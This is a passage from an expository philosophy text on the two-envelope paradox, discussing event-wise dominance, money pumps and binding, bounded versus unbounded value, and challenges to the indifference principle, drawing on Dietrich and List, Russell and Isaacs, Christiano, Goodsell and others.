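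Combining event-wise dominance with expectation maximization leads to sure losses too. In a story by Arntzenius and colleagues, Bill Gates owns a lottery ticket and pays 1 cent to exchange it for a second, which is worth more on average whatever the first turns out to pay. He then pays another cent to get his original ticket back, because it is worth more on average whatever the second turns out to pay, leaving him 2 cents poorer. Event-wise dominance therefore protects against sure losses only if you also give up the preferences that make these exchanges attractive.

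### Binding yourself

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that such losses always indicate irrationality. They describe a two-round game. In the first round, you learn the value of ticket A and can pay 1 cent to receive B's value minus A's. Someone then erases your memory of A's value. In the second round, you learn B's value and can pay 1 cent to receive A's value minus B's. Each payment has a positive expected gain, but if you make both, the transfers cancel and you lose 2 cents.

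Dietrich and List think you reason correctly in each round but lose because you can't bind yourself, that is, commit irrevocably to a plan. They compare this to two friends who agree to share their winnings. Each sits in a separate room, learns the value of one ticket and pays 1 cent, so together they lose 2 cents. The friends have no conflict of interest, and neither made a mistake given what they knew. If you could bind yourself in the 5-cent game, you could take the 5 cents and commit to refusing the later offer, which would leave you with X + 0.05.

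Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects that this changes the decision problem, because an agent who can bind herself has more options. Being omniscient would help her too, but that doesn't excuse a theory whose advice is bad for people who aren't omniscient. Meacham accepts that a theory would have an excuse if no theory could avoid the loss without binding, but some can. One such theory requires an agent to act at each point as she would have wanted to commit herself at the start.

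That theory would have a drawback in Broome's game. Meacham's version compares plans by their expected utility, which is infinite for all the plans here, so it can't rank them without a further criterion. Suppose the chosen plan is to buy the other envelope only if you find at most 1,024 dollars. If you then find 2,048 dollars, you have to refuse an offer that would gain you 204.70 dollars on average. The plan avoids the sure loss, but only because you don't act on the preference that Dietrich and List say you should have after looking. Russell and Isaacs also reject sticking to a plan once it looks bad. They say this "strikes us as giving up", because it leaves decision theory with only one decision to guide.

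They answer Arntzenius and colleagues by separating two arguments. The first is that with infinitely many plans to choose from, every plan may be dominated by another, so you can't be blamed for choosing a dominated one. This doesn't help Lin, because no other plan dominates staying at home, or in the 5-cent game, because no other plan dominates swapping at the start.

The other argument, about binding, does not depend on infinity. People who violate Savage's principle for finite partitions can also choose dominated plans, and they too could blame their inability to bind themselves. If this excuse works, it removes one of the main reasons for accepting the finite principle. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) argue more generally that if binding and the other proposed solutions fail, such examples show that money-pump arguments, which infer irrationality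 from exposure to sure losses, are invalid.

Russell and Isaacs are right that the excuse applies to both principles, but the principles differ in what they require you to give up. You can satisfy the finite principle and still maximize expected value whenever it is finite, whereas you can't if you accept the countable principle and Broome's lotteries are among your options. Someone could therefore accept the finite principle and think an occasional sure loss is worth accepting to keep preferences that otherwise seem reasonable. Russell and Isaacs take this view seriously, since their principle limits how steeply value can rise from one outcome to the next, and they admit that they are "not sure what to think".

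## Giving up unbounded value or indifference instead

You can keep event-wise dominance if you deny that value can grow without limit, as it does for someone for whom twice as much money is always twice as good. Russell and Isaacs do this, although their limit still allows some infinite values.

### Limits on doubling

Russell and Isaacs's condition, Limitedness, rules out any endless sequence of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to the same baseline. Relative to a baseline, such as getting nothing, one prize is at least twice as good as another if a fair coin toss between the first prize and the baseline is at least as good as getting the second prize for certain. If you maximize expected dollars, 2 dollars is twice as good as 1, 4 is twice as good as 2, and so on.

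To see why their Countable Sure Thing Principle requires this, suppose there were such a sequence of prizes x₁, x₂, x₃, …, and a gamble that paid xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Since x₄ is at least twice as good as x₃, a 1/16 chance of x₄ is worth at least as much as a 1/8 chance of x₃. So is a 1/32 chance of x₅, and so is the gamble's chance of each later prize. Eight such chances are together worth at least as much as x₃ for certain, and the gamble includes infinitely many, so it is better than x₃. By the same reasoning, it is better than every prize it could pay.

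Two of these gambles, run with separate coins, then lead to the same contradiction as Broome's envelopes. Given any payoff from one gamble, the other is better, so the principle implies that each is better than the other overall.

Russell and Isaacs also prove a converse. If your preferences are complete and transitive and depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, then Limitedness and the finite version of their principle together imply the countable version. So extending the principle from finite to infinite partitions adds exactly Limitedness. The theorem also assumes the indifference principle, so Russell and Isaacs agree with Dietrich and List on that point.

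Under Limitedness, the amounts in Broome's game can still grow without limit, but their value has to level off. Suppose x dollars have a value of x/(x + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 without reaching it. With Broome's odds of 2/5 for double and 3/5 for half, switching is better if you find less than 250,000 dollars, and keeping is better if you find more. The smallest possible amount above that threshold is 262,144 dollars, and the chance of finding at least that much is below 1 in 1,000. Yet the expected losses from switching in those cases exactly cancel the expected gains in all the others, because both envelopes now have the same finite expected value. Since switching is no longer better at every amount, event-wise dominance does not lead to the paradox.

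Russell and Isaacs allow infinite values, which they illustrate with Maggie, who can stay at home, go to the park or go to the aquarium. She prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the park for certain, so for her the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. She still satisfies Limitedness, because a chance of the park can double only finitely many times before it would exceed 1. After that, she can do better only with some chance of the aquarium, which can also double only finitely many times.

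Limitedness excludes an endless series of outcomes in which each is infinitely better than the last, but it allows one in which each is infinitely less valuable than the last. For example, you may give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on for ever, but you may not reverse the order. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising and say they can't motivate it by intuition. They accept it only because it follows from their argument.

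### A gamble better than itself

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano derives a similar conflict without assuming that preferences are transitive or complete. The proof needs an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, and a dominance principle for infinite mixtures of lotteries.

For someone who maximizes expected dollars, the proof could go like this. A gamble pays nothing with probability 1/2, 1 dollar with probability 1/4, 3 dollars with probability 1/8, 9 dollars with probability 1/16, and so on. We can replace each result with a fair coin toss between nothing and the next higher prize, so that nothing becomes an even chance of 1 dollar, 1 dollar becomes an even chance of 3, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new gamble is better than the old one. But the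 new gamble still pays nothing half the time, 1 dollar a quarter of the time, 3 dollars an eighth of the time, and so on. Its distribution is unchanged, so it would have to be better than itself.

Because Christiano identifies a gamble with its distribution, this proof assumes the indifference principle. Dietrich and List's argument from two partitions doesn't.

Christiano's second result allows arbitrarily large losses as well as gains, and needs only a weaker dominance principle, which compares a gamble with a single fixed outcome. Suppose a gamble wins 1 dollar with probability 1/2, loses 3 with probability 1/4, wins 9 with probability 1/8, loses 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If you pair each win with the loss after it, every pair has a negative average, so the gamble is worse than nothing. But you can also set the first win aside and pair each loss with the win after it. Every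 group then has a positive average, so the gamble is better than nothing. The gain from switching in Broome's game, Y − X, behaves the same way when you group the states by X or by Y.

Christiano considers giving up unbounded value the easiest way out, but doubts that we are free to do so, because the question is what people actually prefer. Christiano first suggests that anyone committed to unbounded value should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, but in a later addition to the post is more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

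### The case for unbounded value

Few people would object to a limit on the value of money. Goodsell accepts Bernoulli's point that a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man, and bases his case for unbounded value on lives instead. Suppose that the value of additional happy lives has an upper limit, and that n happy lives already come very close to it. A fair coin decides the outcome of each of two gambles:

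| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One person lives happily and gets an extra chocolate bar | 100n people are born, but only n survive infancy and live happily |
| No Chocolate | The same person lives happily without the bar | All 100n people live happily |

If n is large enough, an expected utility maximizer has to choose Chocolate, because the bar adds a fixed amount of value while the other 99n lives add almost none. Goodsell finds it ridiculous to treat a chocolate bar as more important than an equal chance of saving 99n people.

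Goodsell adapts the argument from Vann McGee, who applied it to the length of a single life. McGee argued that if value is bounded, there is some future date for which you should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then in exchange for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs observe that this assumes the bar adds the same value whatever your future holds. Goodsell's version doesn't need that assumption, because the chocolate always goes to the same solitary person.

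Russell and Isaacs take seriously another example, from Arntzenius and colleagues. For any chance, however small, Methuselah would give up a dollar for that chance of a sufficiently long extension to his life. Russell and Isaacs see nothing wrong with his preferences, which violate Limitedness if no finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar. They also don't rely on the intuition that nobody should give up a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous reward, because they distrust our intuitions about large numbers. They cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. Their case for Limitedness therefore depends on the arguments from sure losses, information and advice, which they have to weigh against examples like Methuselah's.

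One could also accept unbounded value but deny that any single gamble has unbounded payoffs. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers you the St Petersburg gamble is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that the offer needn't be reliable. Even if the chance of being paid is only 1/n when you win 2ⁿ dollars, the expected value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is still infinite. To rule out such gambles, you would have to show that the chance of payment falls fast enough as the prize grows to keep the expected value finite, and Goodsell finds no argument for this in Jeffrey.

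Goodsell says his theory broadly agrees with Dietrich and List. He uses its consistency to support their view that you can reject dominance over infinite partitions while keeping state-wise dominance. But he leaves open whether to give up unbounded value or the Countable Sure Thing Principle. His consistency proof makes Dietrich and List's position more secure, but it doesn't refute Russell and Isaacs.

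Rejecting the countable principle may also require Dietrich and List to weaken another axiom, finite expectation maximization, which covers lotteries with infinitely many payoffs when their means are finite. Savage's principle lets you value a lottery one payoff at a time, which justifies ranking by expected value when there are finitely many payoffs. With infinitely many, the most natural justification values all the pieces at once and so relies on the countable principle. Goodsell therefore thinks that anyone who rejects that principle should also doubt expectation maximization for lotteries with infinitely many payoffs, even when their means are finite. But Dietrich and List could restrict their axiom to finitely many payoffs and still derive the paradox, because after you look in your envelope, the other has at most two possible amounts.

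### Envelopes with less than a dollar

To answer those who blame the paradox on unbounded value, Dietrich and List describe a version of the game in which each envelope holds a rational number of dollars strictly between 0 and 1. Every pair of such amounts is possible, so neither has to be double the other. The two amounts have the same distribution and can be independent.

In this version, one agent follows maximax and the other follows maximin, so they rank lotteries by their best and worst possible payoffs respectively, instead of by expected value. By the indifference principle, neither has a preference while the envelopes are sealed. Suppose each then finds 90 cents. The maximax agent switches because the other envelope might hold 99 cents, while the maximin agent keeps the 90 cents because the other might hold 1 cent. Each would do the same whatever amount they found, so event-wise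 dominance contradicts their indifference before opening. In Broome's game, the maximax agent also always switches, but the maximin agent keeps the envelope unless it holds 1 dollar.

Bruce Langtry's *The Classical and Maximin Versions of the Two-Envelope Paradox* (2004) also replaces expected value with a worst-case rule. Langtry uses no probabilities and looks for an error in the resulting argument. Dietrich and List still need probabilities for the indifference principle, and they accept the reasoning once an envelope has been opened.

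In their example, no amount below 1 is the highest, so the "maximal value" of a lottery has to mean its least upper bound, the smallest number that no payoff exceeds. Best-case ranking then violates state-wise dominance. The lottery (X + 1)/2 pays more than X in every state, because it lies halfway between X and 1, but both have a least upper bound of 1, so the rule ranks them equally. Worst-case ranking likewise ranks X and X/2 equally. Dietrich and List notice that L and L + 1 can tie in this way when payoffs are unbounded, and suggest applying the rules only to bounded lotteries, but that doesn't help here because all these lotteries are bounded.

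They could solve this by breaking ties with expected values. An agent who did so would prefer (X + 1)/2 to X, remain indifferent between the sealed envelopes, and still switch after finding any amount. So the bounded paradox doesn't depend on violating state-wise dominance.

Even with the tie-break, best-case ranking violates Savage's principle for two events. Suppose two lotteries both pay 1 dollar if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the first pays 50 cents, while the second pays 60 cents with probability 1/10 and nothing otherwise. Given tails, the best-case agent prefers the second lottery, so Savage's principle requires them to prefer it overall. But both lotteries have a best payoff of 1 dollar, so the original rule ranks them equally, and the tie-break favours the first.

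Russell and Isaacs can therefore set the example aside, since they address people who already accept Savage's principle. For an expected utility maximizer with bounded value and standard probabilities, event-wise dominance never fails. But the example shows that the principle is unsafe for some other agents, even when payoffs are bounded. The example still needs infinitely many amounts, because if there were a highest amount, a best-case agent who found it in their envelope would have no reason to switch.

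### Three gambles with the same odds

Dietrich and List call the indifference principle "uncontestable". Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2009) contest it in *Preference for Equivalent Random Variables*, with an example that Goodsell presents using two coins. Someone tosses a nickel until it lands heads, on toss n, and then tosses a dime. Three gambles pay as follows:

| Gamble | Dime lands heads | Dime lands tails |
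|---|---|---|
| W | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| H | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |
| T | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |

H, T and W each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so by the indifference principle all three are equally good. But in every state H and T together pay 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2, which is 2 more than twice what W pays.

To derive a contradiction from this, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane add the premise that if two gambles are equally good, the difference between them is worth nothing. Since H ~ W and W ~ T, both H − W and W − T are worth nothing, so they are equally good. By the same premise, the difference between those two is also worth nothing. But that difference is H + T − 2W, a guaranteed 2 dollars. You therefore have to reject either the premise or the indifference principle, unless you give up transitivity or state-wise dominance.

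Dietrich and List don't assume the premise, and it wouldn't suit their approach, because they want the indifference principle to hold for any attitude to risk. Suppose one bet pays $1 on heads and another pays $1 on tails. A cautious agent is indifferent between the bets, since they have the same distribution, but would rather have nothing than the difference between them, which wins or loses $1 with equal probability.

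Rejecting the premise is a bigger problem for risk-neutral agents, because whether one ticket is as good as another then depends on what else they own. Suppose you hold two tickets that each pay W, and you can exchange one for H and the other for T. Making both exchanges gains you exactly 2 dollars, so you can't be indifferent to both the first exchange and the second. Yet you would be indifferent between any two of these tickets if you held nothing else. In Goodsell's ranking by capped expected values, both exchanges are improvements. With payoffs capped at 1,024 dollars, the expected value is 20 dollars for 2W, about 20.50 for H + W and about 22 for H + T.

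You also lose a convenient foundation for decision theory. Goodsell studies a stronger version of the premise, on which one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when the difference between them is at least as good as nothing. Together with modest assumptions, it implies both Savage's principle and the rule that adding the same sum to two lotteries doesn't change their ranking. Without it, you have to assume or justify both separately. If you do, and keep the indifference principle, you can recover the stronger premise for any two lotteries whose difference has only finitely many possible values, but this doesn't cover H and W, whose difference has infinitely many.

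Meacham calls the indifference principle a "Moorean fact", meaning that it is more certain than any argument against it. Meacham proposes a compromise in which, if neither of two lotteries is better, the difference between them is neither better nor worse than nothing. This blocks the contradiction, but only if some lotteries are incomparable. For example, H − W could be neither better than nothing, nor worse, nor equally good.

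Keeping the original premise has worse consequences. At most one pair among W, H and T can then be equally good, so you must treat some gambles as unequal or incomparable even though they give every payoff the same probability. Goodsell adds that, to compare two gambles, you might need to know how an untossed coin would have landed. Suppose you can play an ordinary St Petersburg gamble or replace its first toss with the toss of a spare coin. If the spare coin would have landed the same way as the original, the difference is zero in every state, so the options are equally good. If the two coins are independent, the difference has no expected value, and you can't use the premise to compare the options. If you accept the indifference principle, you can ignore how the coin would have landed because the odds are the same. Goodsell concludes that the consequences of giving up the principle are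 probably too bad to accept. This seems right, although it can be disputed.

Even if you give up the indifference principle, you can still be indifferent between the sealed envelopes. Goodsell shows that the stronger premise is compatible with any single case of indifference between lotteries with the same distribution, but not with all such cases at once. So you could accept the premise and X ~ Y, and treat Y − X as worth nothing. But if you maximize finite expectations, you would still have to reject event-wise dominance, because the two conflict even without the indifference principle.
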